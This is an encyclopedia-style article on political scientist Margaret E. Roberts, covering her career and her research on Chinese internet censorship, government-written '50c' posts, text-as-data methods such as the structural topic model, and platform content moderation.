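# Margaret E. Roberts: Career and Research on Censorship, Text Analysis and AI

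## Career, posts and honors

Margaret E. Roberts, who also goes by Molly, is a professor of political science at the University of California San Diego, where she holds a Chancellor's Associates Endowed Chair. She studies how governments, especially China's, control information. On 1 July 2026 she became director of the university's 21st Century China Center, a think tank and research center on China and US-China relations. According to UC San Diego Today's *Margaret Roberts Named Director of UC San Diego’s 21st Century China Center*, she succeeded Victor Shih, who had led the center since 2023.

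Roberts measures what the Chinese state deletes, blocks and writes. She also develops statistical methods for analyzing large collections of text, because the evidence on censorship and propaganda includes far more posts and articles than a team could read. She has done nearly all of this research with coauthors. The main exception is her 2018 book *Censored*, on why censorship works even when people can get around it.

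### From Stanford to San Diego

Roberts earned a BA in international relations and economics and an MS in statistics from Stanford in 2009. She completed a doctorate in government at Harvard in 2014 under Gary King, a specialist in quantitative methods. Her work on censorship and on the structural topic model began there. This statistical model finds the topics in a set of documents and estimates how they vary with facts such as date or author.

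She joined UC San Diego in 2014. She was an assistant professor shortly before *Censored* was published. By 2022 she was a full professor and was also affiliated with the university's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute. She now has a dual appointment in the School of Social Sciences and the School of Global Policy and Strategy.

Roberts has worked repeatedly with the same co-authors. She wrote three widely read studies of Chinese censorship and propaganda with King and Jennifer Pan, then a fellow doctoral student at Harvard and now a professor at Stanford. Brandon Stewart, another Harvard contemporary and now a sociologist at Princeton, helped build the structural topic model and has worked with her on methods ever since. Justin Grimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote the textbook *Text as Data* (2022) with Roberts and Stewart. In her research on AI, Roberts has also worked with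 younger scholars. Eddie Yang was a student researcher at San Diego when he and Roberts wrote a 2021 paper on how censored encyclopedias affect language software. Hannah Waight, a sociologist, is first author on a 2025 study of government-written news in China and on the 2026 *Nature* study of state media in AI training data.

### The China Center and the China Data Lab

Susan Shirk founded the 21st Century China Center in 2011. She had been deputy assistant secretary of state from 1997 to 2000, responsible for US policy toward China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Mongolia, and the center has always worked partly on policy. It funds research, runs conferences and public lectures, and brings scholars together with officials and business people. The 21st Century China Center's *2025* (2025) lists more than 18 academic papers, seven policy analyses and 19 public lectures that year. The center also held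 two forums, in Washington and La Jolla, that drew senior members of the Trump administration's national security team and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

Directing the center gives Roberts a more public role in policy than her research posts did. In September 2026 it published a report on Chinese direct investment in the United States, which recommends judging investments case by case and weighing their economic benefits against the security risks. A group of 18 experts led by Peter Cowhey, a former dean of the school, produced the report and held its last meeting in June, before Roberts took over. In *UC San Diego Report Proposes ‘Selective Openness’ to Chinese Investment in U.S.*, Kiderra and Guang quote her as director, supporting the report and calling its subject "exactly the kind of problem where rigorous research and dialogue" can improve policy.

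The China Data Lab is the part of the center closest to her own research. According to the 21st Century China Center's *2018 Annual Report*, the center launched the lab in 2018 after a year of preparation, with Roberts and the political scientist Yiqing Xu in charge. Xu later moved to Stanford. Ruixue Jia, an economist at San Diego, became co-director with Roberts, and the center's *Members* lists both in that post at a time when Shih was still director of the center.

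The 21st Century China Center's *China Data Lab* says that China studies had long been the domain of scholars trained in history and anthropology who had spent years learning the language. The center wanted the lab to test and correct that kind of knowledge with data, and to bring the study of China closer to mainstream social science. The lab collects datasets, trains researchers and supports projects on the Chinese internet, the careers of officials, public opinion and Chinese companies abroad. By 2024 it had added material from the social media platforms WeChat and Xiaohongshu, and scholars at New York University, Princeton and the University of Hong Kong were using its data.

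Roberts has also directed the lab's survey project, "China from the Ground Up". It began in May 2019 and had reached 21 waves by 2025, each with about 1,000 respondents in China. The early waves asked about the trade dispute with the United States, the Hong Kong protests and the social credit system. Later ones covered the sudden end of the zero-COVID policy and the use of AI in public services. The researchers recruit by quota, setting in advance the shares of respondents by gender, age, education and region. Quotas make a sample resemble the population on those traits only. China Data Lab's *China from the Ground Up* warns that the results describe urban internet users, and that respondents may favor answers in line with the regime's preferences. The second problem is hard to fix with a larger sample, and it is a good reason to study what people in China write and read, as Roberts does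 in most of her work, as well as their survey answers.

### Honors

*Censored* won the Goldsmith Book Award, and *Foreign Affairs* named it one of the best books of 2018. The American Political Science Association's human rights section and its information technology and politics section each gave it their best book award. The association's political communication section later named it the best book of the decade.

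Roberts has also been honored for her methods. In 2014 the association's political methodology section gave an award to a paper on using topic models to analyze survey answers written in respondents' own words. The Society for Political Methodology made her and Grimmer fellows in 2024; King was among the original fellows in 2008. According to the society's *Fellows*, the fellowship is for outstanding contributions to political methodology that have had a major international impact on later scholarship.

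The largest prize is the 2022 Max Planck-Humboldt Research Award, which Germany's Max Planck Society and Alexander von Humboldt Foundation give each year to a researcher working outside Germany. It carries 1.5 million euros for research in Germany and 80,000 euros for the winner personally. The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck-Humboldt Research Award for studies on censorship and disinformation* (2022) credits Roberts with pioneering work on topic models and with uncovering how the Chinese state uses information technology for censorship. The announcement somewhat loosely describes a strategy of flooding the internet with irrelevant content "to divide the people", whereas King, Pan and Roberts call the purpose "strategic distraction" in the title of their 2017 article on the subject.

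### Content moderation on social media platforms

Roberts used the award money to move from studying state censorship to studying the rules of private companies. She formed a research group with Yannis Theocharis of the Technical University of Munich and Nils Weidmann of the University of Konstanz to study content moderation, the process by which social media platforms decide what users may post. They planned to work together for an initial five years. In the Technical University of Munich's *Analyzing the behavior of social media platforms*, Roberts explains that they chose the subject because moderation is everywhere, yet users often do not know what platforms take down or why.

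Platforms do publish rules, so the team began with those. In *Written for Lawyers or Users?* (2025), Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues collected the moderation policies of 132 popular platforms and measured the length and difficulty of 89 sets of community guidelines. The largest platforms were the most likely to publish guidelines, but theirs tended to be the longest and most complex. In *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?* (2026), Quint, Theocharis and colleagues then asked people in a laboratory to judge whether posts broke the rules of ten platforms. The participants disagreed with one another, especially where the rules were long. A shortened version of Meta's guidelines did not reduce the disagreement, possibly because the rules themselves were still as complicated as before.

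Platforms also rely on users to report bad content, and *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al., 2026) examines who does so. Surveys usually rely on people's own word that they have reported something. This team worked with REspect!, a German organization that accepts reports of possibly illegal posts. European Union law requires platforms to give its notices priority. Everyone who filed a report received a link to the survey, so the 699 respondents were confirmed reporters. The team compared them with 1,353 people from an online panel that approximated the German population. The reporters were older, more often male, better educated, far more politically active and markedly further to the left. They also put more weight on protection from harm when it conflicted with free speech.

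A platform that relies on user reports therefore receives them mostly from a narrow group. It is less certain how widely this result applies. Only 5 to 11 percent of those who filed a report in a given month took the survey, and people who report to an outside organization may differ from those who use the platform's own report button. The researchers also had to discard 156 inauthentic responses after opponents of REspect! attacked the survey.

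### Chinese courts and American scientists

In two other projects, Roberts applies the same habits to records that have little to do with social media. With the legal scholars Benjamin Liebman of Columbia and Rachel Stern of Berkeley, she has studied the judgments that Chinese courts post online. The collaboration has produced six papers since 2017. For *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023), the team had its own copy of the public database, so it could see which criminal cases later disappeared. The deletions followed no single clear rule. Liebman, Stern, Roberts and their co-author Xiaohan Wu attribute them to several overlapping and often improvised concerns, including the courts' image and the risk of copycat crimes.

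The other project concerns pressure from the American side. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders over undisclosed foreign ties, chiefly to China. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts, Ye Wang and Yang used publication records to compare American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's. The comparison rules out causes that affected all internationally connected scientists alike, but it does not as easily separate the NIH's actions from other pressures on ties with China in the same years, such as the Justice Department's prosecutions of researchers.

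### Three forms of online censorship, and text as data

Chinese authorities and companies censor the internet in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. The Great Firewall blocks connections to foreign websites from inside China, so a person in Shanghai who tries to open a blocked site sees a page that fails to load. Users can still reach the site through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad.

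Chinese platforms use keyword blocking before a message is published. Software compares the message with a list of forbidden terms and, if it finds a match, blocks it or holds it for review. Users often get past the list by substituting a word that sounds the same or a character that looks similar.

Post removal is the deletion of a social media post after publication. Platform staff do most of it, since the government holds companies responsible for what their users write. Human censors can recognize disguised words or ironic remarks that a list of terms would miss. Removal is easier for researchers to study than blocking by software, which stops a message before it becomes public. A deleted post was visible for a time, so anyone who copied it then can check later whether it is gone.

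Such a check soon produces more text than people can read, so Roberts and her colleagues treat text as data by turning documents into numbers and analyzing the numbers. In the simplest version, a computer counts words and builds a table W with one row for each document and one column for each word, where W<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times word j occurs in document i. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software must first decide where each one ends.

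If researchers know the categories they want, they can label a sample of documents by hand, and an algorithm learns from the labels how to sort the rest. Otherwise, they can use a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. "The tool does the filtering on its own using word probability distribution," Roberts told the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation (2023). She decides afterwards what topic the words in each group share.

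Counting words discards their order, so "Police attacked protesters" and "protesters attacked police" produce the same row in the table. This loss rarely matters when sorting a million posts by subject, but it can make the results useless for identifying whom a post's writer blames. Someone still has to read a sample of the documents to check whether the counts measure what they appear to.

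## Harvard, 2009 to 2014: tracking deleted posts and modeling text

Roberts began her doctorate in 2009 planning to write about international trade. She had taken Chinese classes as an undergraduate and spent a semester in Beijing, and she wanted to use data to explain why China's economy was growing so fast. Then King wrote to her and Pan. He had downloaded more Chinese blog posts about workers' protests than anyone could read and wanted a way to organize them by computer.

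Roberts recounts in the Humboldt Foundation's *Margaret E. Roberts* that the team labeled some of the posts as positive or negative about the protests so that a program could learn to sort the rest. About six months into the work, she could not tell which way one post leaned, so she typed in its web address to see the original. She found only a notice that the entry was no longer available. When she tried other addresses, she found that more posts were gone, especially those favorable to the protests. King had copied the posts before someone removed them, so the team could still read them.

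Roberts wrote a program that regularly revisited the pages to check whether they were still online. She had to space out the visits because websites block a computer that sends too many requests. She also gave up trade as a thesis subject.

### What Chinese websites removed in 2011

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) set out two theories of why censors remove posts. Under the state critique theory, censors remove posts that criticize the state, its leaders or its policies. Under the theory of collective action potential, they remove posts about events that could lead many people to protest or otherwise act together outside government control, whatever the posts say about the government. A post that cheers on strikers could be removed for either reason, because it usually criticizes someone in power and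 may also encourage other people to join in.

The theories make the same prediction about an angry post supporting a riot. Their predictions differ for criticism unconnected to any protest and for praise of the government during a protest, so the team needed many posts of these two kinds.

The team downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. Sina's blog service supplied 59 percent, and the rest came from smaller sites, including local forums. A random sample of everything would have contained few posts on any one subject, so the team first chose 85 topics. These ranged from ones they expected to be highly sensitive, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, to a popular online game. Keyword searches produced 3,674,698 posts, and the team drew 127,283 of these at random for closer analysis.

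Their software then revisited each page repeatedly. Removals were easy to distinguish from technical faults because the sites put up notices, some with cartoon police officers. Most removals happened within 24 hours of publication. The team could collect posts before they were removed because it downloaded them automatically, while the censors mostly read them by hand.

Sites removed about 13 percent of all posts. The team's own guesses about sensitivity explained little of the variation: the removal rate was 24 percent for the topics they had rated most sensitive, 17 percent for the middle group and 16 percent for the lowest. Events mattered far more. Online discussion of a topic tends to jump when something happens, and the team found 87 such bursts. They identified the event behind each one and sorted the events by type. An event had collective action potential if it met any of three conditions:

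- it involved a protest or a crowd offline
- it concerned people who had organized collective action before
- it concerned nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest before.

Two people who applied these rules separately agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

For each burst, the team subtracted the topic's removal rate at other times from its rate during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. One of the most heavily censored events was a nonpolitical rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when a rumor spread in Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protects against radiation. The theory of collective action potential does not explain two exceptions, pornography and criticism of the censors, which had high removal rates all the time.

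The team still had to separate criticism from praise. They used software that estimates what share of a set of posts belongs to each category, after people have labeled a small sample. This gave the share of removed posts that were critical, but the team wanted the share of critical posts that sites had removed. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

removal rate among critical posts = (r × c) / [r × c + (1 − r) × k]

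Here r is the share of all posts that sites removed, c is the share of removed posts that were critical, and k is the share of the remaining posts that were critical. Suppose sites remove 20 of 100 posts, and 10 of those 20 are critical, and 20 of the remaining 80 are critical. Sites have then removed 10 of the 30 critical posts, or 33 percent. The team also checked the software on 1,000 hand-labeled posts about labor strikes. They trained it on 100 of them, and its estimates for the other 900 matched the true shares within the margin of error.

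The table sets the predictions beside the average removal rates for three collective action events and three policy or news topics.

| Kind of post | State critique theory | Collective action theory | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, about a collective action event | Remove | Remove | About 80% |
| Supportive, about a collective action event | Leave | Remove | About 80% |
| Critical, about a policy or other news | Remove | Leave | About 10% |
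| Supportive, about a policy or other news | Leave | Leave | About 10% |

Posts drawn at random from all the bursts showed the same pattern. A post accusing the city government of Yulin of greed and inhumanity stayed up. Censors removed another that condemned a man who had set off bombs in Fuzhou over the demolition of his home, and that praised the government's compensation for people in his position.

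These results depend on how the team classified events. It counted Ai Weiwei's arrest as a collective action event because he had organized people in the past, but he was also one of the government's best-known critics. The similar removal rate for posts supporting the government is better evidence, because a censor who wanted only to protect the state's image would have left them up.

### The 2014 experiment

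In the 2013 study, the team could download only published posts, so it missed any that software had held for review beforehand. If filters stopped the harshest criticism at that stage, the criticism left online would make censors seem more tolerant than they were. People who write about protests may also differ from other users in ways that affect how censors treat them.

For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, 97 of them among China's top blogging sites and the other three the country's largest services similar to Twitter. In three rounds between April and July 2013, the team's assistants wrote 1,200 different posts about events then in the news. They modeled the posts on real ones, kept them between 100 and 200 characters, and used the same keywords in the versions for and against the government.

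Each account submitted two posts. One account might support the government in a post about a protest and criticize it in a post about a policy, while another did the reverse. The team randomly assigned these pairs, the order of the posts and the events they discussed, so differences between accounts or sites could not systematically favor one kind of post.

Censors were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to stop or remove a post about a collective action event than a post about another event. Whether a post supported the government made almost no difference. Across 12 topics, the estimates of this effect were evenly split between positive and negative, and only one was clearly different from zero.

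Two-thirds of the sites used review before publication, which caught 40 percent of the team's submissions. Of those, 63 percent never appeared. But this review accounted for almost none of the difference in censorship between collective action events and others, because the software looked for keywords and was bad at finding what the censors wanted. It held posts in favor of the government slightly more often than posts against it. For example, posts that praised a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts that attacked it. People then corrected the software's choices by hand. The 2013 study did miss posts stopped before publication, but that does not explain its result.

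To see the system from the inside, the team also set up a social media site in China and kept it closed to everyone else. They rented server space and installed standard forum software, which could hold posts for review by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. Support staff gave advice on complying with government rules. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, King told an audience in September 2013 that the researchers asked, "How do we stay out of trouble with the Chinese government?"

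The software provider's staff suggested two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, the team estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government. The provider also had a list of keywords for review, dated April 2013, which contained every keyword the team had inferred from its own posts that had been held, except those about later events.

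One weakness of the experiment is that random assignment made the accounts comparable but not the events, which differed in much more than their potential to start a protest. There were only four collective action events, among them a Tibetan woman's self-immolation and a clash in Xinjiang in which 24 people died. The other topics included a stock market crash and fines for driving through yellow lights.

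The team tried to address this by examining bursts of discussion that mentioned sensitive names but did not involve a protest. Removal rates were low: 12 percent for Tibet, 10 percent for Xinjiang and 6 percent for Ai Weiwei. However, the posts concerned a love story set in Lhasa, jokes about a government office with a 54-character name, and artists' cats. The results show that a sensitive name is not enough to get a post removed, but they are weak evidence of how censors treated serious criticism on the same subjects.

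A better test came in December 2013, when President Xi Jinping bought lunch at a steamed bun shop in Beijing. The visit set off arguments about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts about it. They estimated that censors removed 18 percent of the posts critical of Xi and 14 percent of the supportive ones, a difference within the margin of error.

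### Criticism the government had asked for

The Chinese government sometimes invites the public to comment on proposed policies, and websites have little reason to delete complaints the government requested. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 sample coincided with such campaigns. King, Pan and Roberts had counted invited and uninvited criticism together. The low removal rate for criticism of policies could therefore partly reflect the invitations, and websites might delete uninvited criticism more often.

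Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalyzed the study's aggregate data, examined Chinese censorship directives and used a statistical thought experiment. They concluded that the evidence supports a more conservative version of the original thesis.

Their objection applies mainly to one row of the table, critical posts about policies and other news. It does not explain why censors removed posts that supported the government during protests. It also does not fit the posts about Xi's lunch, because nobody had asked for comments on it, though that is only one case. The 2014 experiment does not rule out the objection. Although the team wrote the policy posts itself, censors might still have treated them leniently if the government had invited comments on the same topics.

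Other evidence suggests that the kind of criticism matters. In *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) ran a survey experiment with about 60 Chinese media professionals, who tended to tolerate complaints about the government's performance and to block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. Content that combined the two was far more likely to be blocked. The sample is small, and the experiment measured survey answers rather than actual removals. The 2013 study also contains counterexamples, such as a post that stayed online although its writer called democracy within the Party an excuse for one-party rule.

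The finding that has held up best is that censors concentrated on removing posts about events that might bring people together, even when the posts praised the government. The 2014 article's broader claim, that Chinese people can say "whatever they like about the state", goes too far. In 2013 the same team had warned that its data missed arrests, threats and the self-censorship they cause, and that the discussions it could not observe probably interested the government most.

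### The structural topic model

While studying censorship, Roberts also worked on topic models, which don't need categories chosen in advance. She built a tool for topic analysis as her final project in a machine learning course at Harvard. Roberts and Stewart developed the structural topic model with the political scientist Dustin Tingley and the statistician Edoardo Airoldi, and the four presented it at a workshop in 2013. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley later released it as a free package for R, a programming language for statistics.

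In the model, a topic is a probability distribution over words: a list of every word in the vocabulary with the probability that the topic produces it. A document is a mixture of topics. Take a vocabulary of only three words and two topics:

| Word | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| police | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| land | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| price | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If a post is 75 percent topic 1 and 25 percent topic 2, the probability that any word in it is "police" is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.35 for "land" and 0.25 for "price".

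The best-known earlier topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, ignores facts such as a document's date or author when estimating these shares. Some later models added dates or authors. The structural topic model lets researchers include whichever facts they think matter:

θ<sub>d</sub> ~ LogisticNormal(X<sub>d</sub>γ, Σ)

The symbol θ<sub>d</sub> stands for the topic shares of document d, which add up to 1. X<sub>d</sub> is a row of facts about the document, such as its date or the type of website it came from. The coefficients in γ describe how each fact raises or lowers each topic's share, and the software estimates them from the text. Σ describes how much topic shares vary among documents with the same facts, and which topics tend to rise or fall together. "Logistic-normal" means the model draws numbers from a bell curve centered on X<sub>d</sub>γ and converts them into shares between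 0 and 1.

With two topics, a single number η for each document determines both topics' shares. The share of topic 1 is e<sup>η</sup>/(1 + e<sup>η</sup>), and the rest is topic 2. Let X<sub>d</sub> be (1, 0) for a post on a national website and (1, 1) for a post on a local one, where the leading 1 stands for the baseline. Suppose the estimated coefficients in γ are −1.1 and 2.2.

For a national post, X<sub>d</sub>γ = −1.1, which gives topic 1 a typical share of 25 percent. For a local post, X<sub>d</sub>γ = −1.1 + 2.2 = 1.1, and the typical share is 75 percent. The value drawn for an individual local post might be 0.7 or 1.5 instead of 1.1, for a share of 67 or 82 percent.

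A researcher starts with only the word counts and the facts in X<sub>d</sub>. The software searches for the topics, shares and coefficients that best account for them. It can also let a topic's wording vary, to allow for two newspapers covering the same subject in different words.

The researcher still has to name the topics. A topic containing "police" and "land" might be about protests over seized farmland or crime in the countryside, and the researcher has to read the posts to find out which. The researcher also chooses the number of topics, and choosing too few merges separate subjects while choosing too many splits a single subject. Even with the number fixed, the software can produce different topics depending on where its search begins, a problem that Roberts, Stewart and Tingley discussed in a 2016 chapter. The coefficients also don't establish causes. Local websites may carry more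 of a topic because their users or censors differ, or because more of the relevant events happen nearby.

### *Text as Data*

Roberts, Grimmer and Stewart made these cautions part of a general approach in their 2022 textbook. They judge a model of a collection of texts by whether it helps with a particular task, rather than looking for one correct model, and a model that is good for one task may be poor for another. A researcher who wants new ideas about a set of documents can try several topic models and keep whichever organizes them in the most interesting way. Measurement is stricter, because once the researcher has settled on a concept, such as criticism of the state, the computer's labels have to agree with those of careful human readers.

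The book also covers the risk of developing categories and testing them on the same documents. A topic can reflect an accident of one collection, and a test on that collection will then seem to confirm it. The book recommends splitting the documents at the start, then developing the categories on one part and testing them on the other.

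## San Diego, 2014 onward: why censorship works when it can be evaded

In her 2018 book *Censored*, Roberts argues that censorship in China works even though internet users can get around much of it, because few people have a reason to make the effort. A VPN opens blocked websites, and platforms rarely delete every post on a subject, so a patient user can often find one that is still up. Many observers had concluded that censorship with these gaps could not work.

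In an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts said that most people, in China as elsewhere, are busy and not very interested in politics. A small obstacle to getting information can therefore have a large effect on what they learn.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts divides censorship into three mechanisms, which she first set out in her 2014 dissertation. Fear works through the threat of punishment for sharing or reading something, as when a journalist drops a story because of what officials might do. It deters only people who know about the threat. Friction increases the time, effort or money needed to reach information. Examples include the Great Firewall, slow web pages, reordered search results and post removal. Friction works even on people who don't know they are being censored. Flooding crowds information out with other content, for instance when officials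 post hundreds of cheerful comments after a riot.

Relying on fear alone would hurt a government. Visible censorship angers people, and in a 2015 working paper Roberts reported that experiencing it emboldens internet users and lowers their support for the government. Fear also silences the complaints that leaders in Beijing rely on to learn about corrupt local officials. If China cut itself off from the outside world, as North Korea largely has, it would lose trade, travel and academic exchange.

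The alternative is what Roberts calls a "tax on information". People who badly want a banned article can still get it, but most others never look. The government can also deny responsibility, since a slow-loading page might have a technical fault. It can then save its threats for journalists and social media users with large followings.

The book includes survey evidence on why so few people evade the firewall. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this evidence as showing that people either don't know the firewall exists or find evading it difficult and bothersome.

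Behavior on Twitter fits these answers. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, compared mainland China, where the firewall blocks Twitter, with Hong Kong, where it does not. Using geotagged posts from 2014, they estimated that about 160,000 people a day tweeted from the mainland, or 0.026 percent of its internet users. About 90,000 did so in Hong Kong, or 1.7 percent, roughly 65 times the mainland rate. The firewall is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Hong Kong is also richer and more international. Still, hardly anyone on the mainland used Twitter, even though VPNs were available and the government did not punish people for using them.

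Roberts started her doctoral research wanting to know how censorship affects collective action. In the book, she instead measures how it affects access to information, and she told Chen that she could say little about censorship's effect on opinions or actions.

### What 50c posts contain

The name "50c" comes from a rumor that the government pays half a yuan, about eight US cents, for each comment. Journalists and most scholars believed that the writers argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts believed this too, until their research for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), in which they studied an archive that an anonymous blogger released in December 2014. The archive contained emails from 2013 and 2014 to and from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province.

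People who wrote 50c posts had emailed copies to the office to claim credit. The team extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 emails. More than 200 government bodies, including the tax bureau and the district court, contributed 99.3 percent of the posts. The team found no sign that the writers received 50 cents or any other extra pay.

The team sorted the posts into five categories. They did the same with posts by people other social media users had accused of belonging to the "50c party", and with probable 50c posts from 100 other counties.

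| Kind of post | Posts by accused users | Leaked Zhanggong posts | Probable 50c posts, 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting of foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | 4% |
| Argumentative praise or criticism | 36% | Almost none | 4% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | Very few | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | 80% | 64% |

Cheerleading included patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and thanks to revolutionary martyrs. One leaked post reads simply "I love China".

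To find 50c posts in counties without leaked emails, the team needed a rule that didn't depend on what the posts were about. They chose Weibo accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post by the county government. Within the leaked archive, the mix of posts was similar for accounts that fit this rule and accounts that didn't.

The rule could also fit an ordinary citizen with few followers, so the team tested it with a survey. Posing as ordinary users, they sent private messages that praised the account holder's writing and asked about experience with "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of the suspected 50c writers who answered, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known 50c writers from Zhanggong and 19 percent of a random sample of other users.

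The team took the first two figures to mean that all the suspected writers who answered had been correctly identified. The lack of a clear difference between two groups is weak support for that conclusion. Only 6.5 percent of the people they contacted replied, and the team withheld the sample size to protect respondents, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the survey could have missed. The survey still makes it unlikely that most of the suspected accounts belonged to ordinary users.

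### Why officials write them

The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and called the incident terrorism. By 8:00 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream" slogan. Another burst, of 3,500 posts, followed an explosion at Urumqi's railway station.

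King and colleagues concluded that the government wanted to distract people from events that might bring them into the streets. The same kind of events had led censors to remove posts in the 2013 and 2014 studies. In Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, King compared the tactic to ending a family argument by suggesting ice cream.

The archive is better evidence of what officials wrote than of why. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts, praised martyrs and veterans around the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honor their dead. The team noted that the festival has often been an occasion for protest, but officials who weren't thinking about protest would probably also have posted about martyrs that week. The team could not measure how much the posts distracted people.

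### From one district to 448 million posts

The article's best-known number is its estimate that officials write about 448 million 50c posts a year. The team reached it in four steps:

1. The archive held 30,215 posts from one 12-month period. The team knew of 1,031 Zhanggong accounts that fit their rule, and 202 of these appeared in the archive. They assumed that the archive held the same share of all 50c posts as of these accounts, so Zhanggong's total was 30,215 × 1,031 / 202 = 154,216.
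2. About 62 percent of Zhanggong's 468,461 residents used the internet, which gives 0.531 posts per user.
3. The team applied this rate to Jiangxi province. They estimated its internet users from its urban and rural populations, at about 20.1 million, and got 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided 10.65 million by 14.68 million, another count of Jiangxi's internet users, to get 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying this by China's 617.58 million users gave 448 million.

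The third and fourth steps use different numbers of internet users for the same province. If both steps use the same number, whichever it is, the rate stays at 0.531 and the national total comes to about 328 million.

The assumption that Zhanggong is typical matters more. The district belonged to the Jiangxi Soviet, the territory Mao Zedong and other Communist leaders established in 1931, and its officials may be unusually keen on revolutionary history. If officials elsewhere wrote half as many posts per internet user, the total would be about half as large. The team could not calculate a margin of error, so they set out their assumptions for others to change. The estimate is best read as hundreds of millions of posts.

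Slightly more than half of the 448 million posts would be comments on government websites. The other 212 million would make up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial platforms. (The article's figure of one in 178 is the ratio for all 448 million.) Spread evenly over the year, they would hardly distract anyone, so flooding on commercial platforms depends on the bursts.

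### The *Global Times* replies

In 2016 a reporter obtained an early draft and published a story about it. Within days, some 5,000 news outlets had covered the research. The *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded with an editorial in Chinese only. It defended public opinion guidance as necessary and claimed that Chinese society generally agreed.

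King and colleagues treated the editorial as an accidental survey of the Chinese government. Because the newspaper had summarized their findings without disputing them, they inferred that the government had tacitly confirmed that 50c posts existed and that the emails were authentic. This inference goes further than the evidence allows, because the editorial was not an official statement, as they acknowledged, and its writers may have had no way of checking the emails. The writers also implied that the team had confused 50c posts with those of unauthorized groups, which is a disagreement about who wrote them.

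The team checked the claim about public agreement against online comments. Among comments on the newspaper's own website that expressed an opinion, 82 percent supported public opinion guidance. On Weibo, 30 percent supported it and 63 percent were critical.

### When people make the effort

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to study what happens when friction cuts people off from something they use every day. They collected 419,279 public Instagram posts from that September and October that were tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone still posting from the mainland after the block had to be using a VPN or a similar tool.

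The average number of people in their sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so friction deterred nearly half the users. Many of the 53 percent who kept posting seem to have got a VPN to do so, since the app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the firewall to stay on Instagram. The range is wide because they had to guess what share of users post on a given day and tag their location.

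People who used a VPN to reach Instagram could also reach other blocked sites. On the day Instagram was blocked, the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China increased by more than 600 percent. The new users showed little interest in politics at first. Almost 80 percent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and only 1 percent of their first tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics. By their second day, they were mentioning it about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

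Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" because people who evade censorship to keep up a habit also come across political information. The protests are a less likely cause of the jump, since they had begun three days earlier without a similar rise in Twitter use, and there was no jump on the 29th in Hong Kong, which the block did not affect.

The authors expect the effect mainly when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace and the risk of punishment is low. The government restricted Google more gradually, slowing the site for years after a dispute in 2010 and blocking it outright only in 2014, which gave users time to leave.

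A crisis can have a similar effect without any new censorship. Chang and colleagues, including Hobbs and Roberts, studied the lockdown of Wuhan and nearby cities in January 2020. The number of people tweeting in Chinese from mainland China rose by up to 40 percent and later settled about 10 percent above its earlier level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, activity doubled and was still double a month later.

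People also read about topics other than the virus. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had 3.63 times as many new followers from the mainland as expected from earlier trends, and activists had 2.97 times as many. About nine in ten of these followers were still following such accounts a year later.

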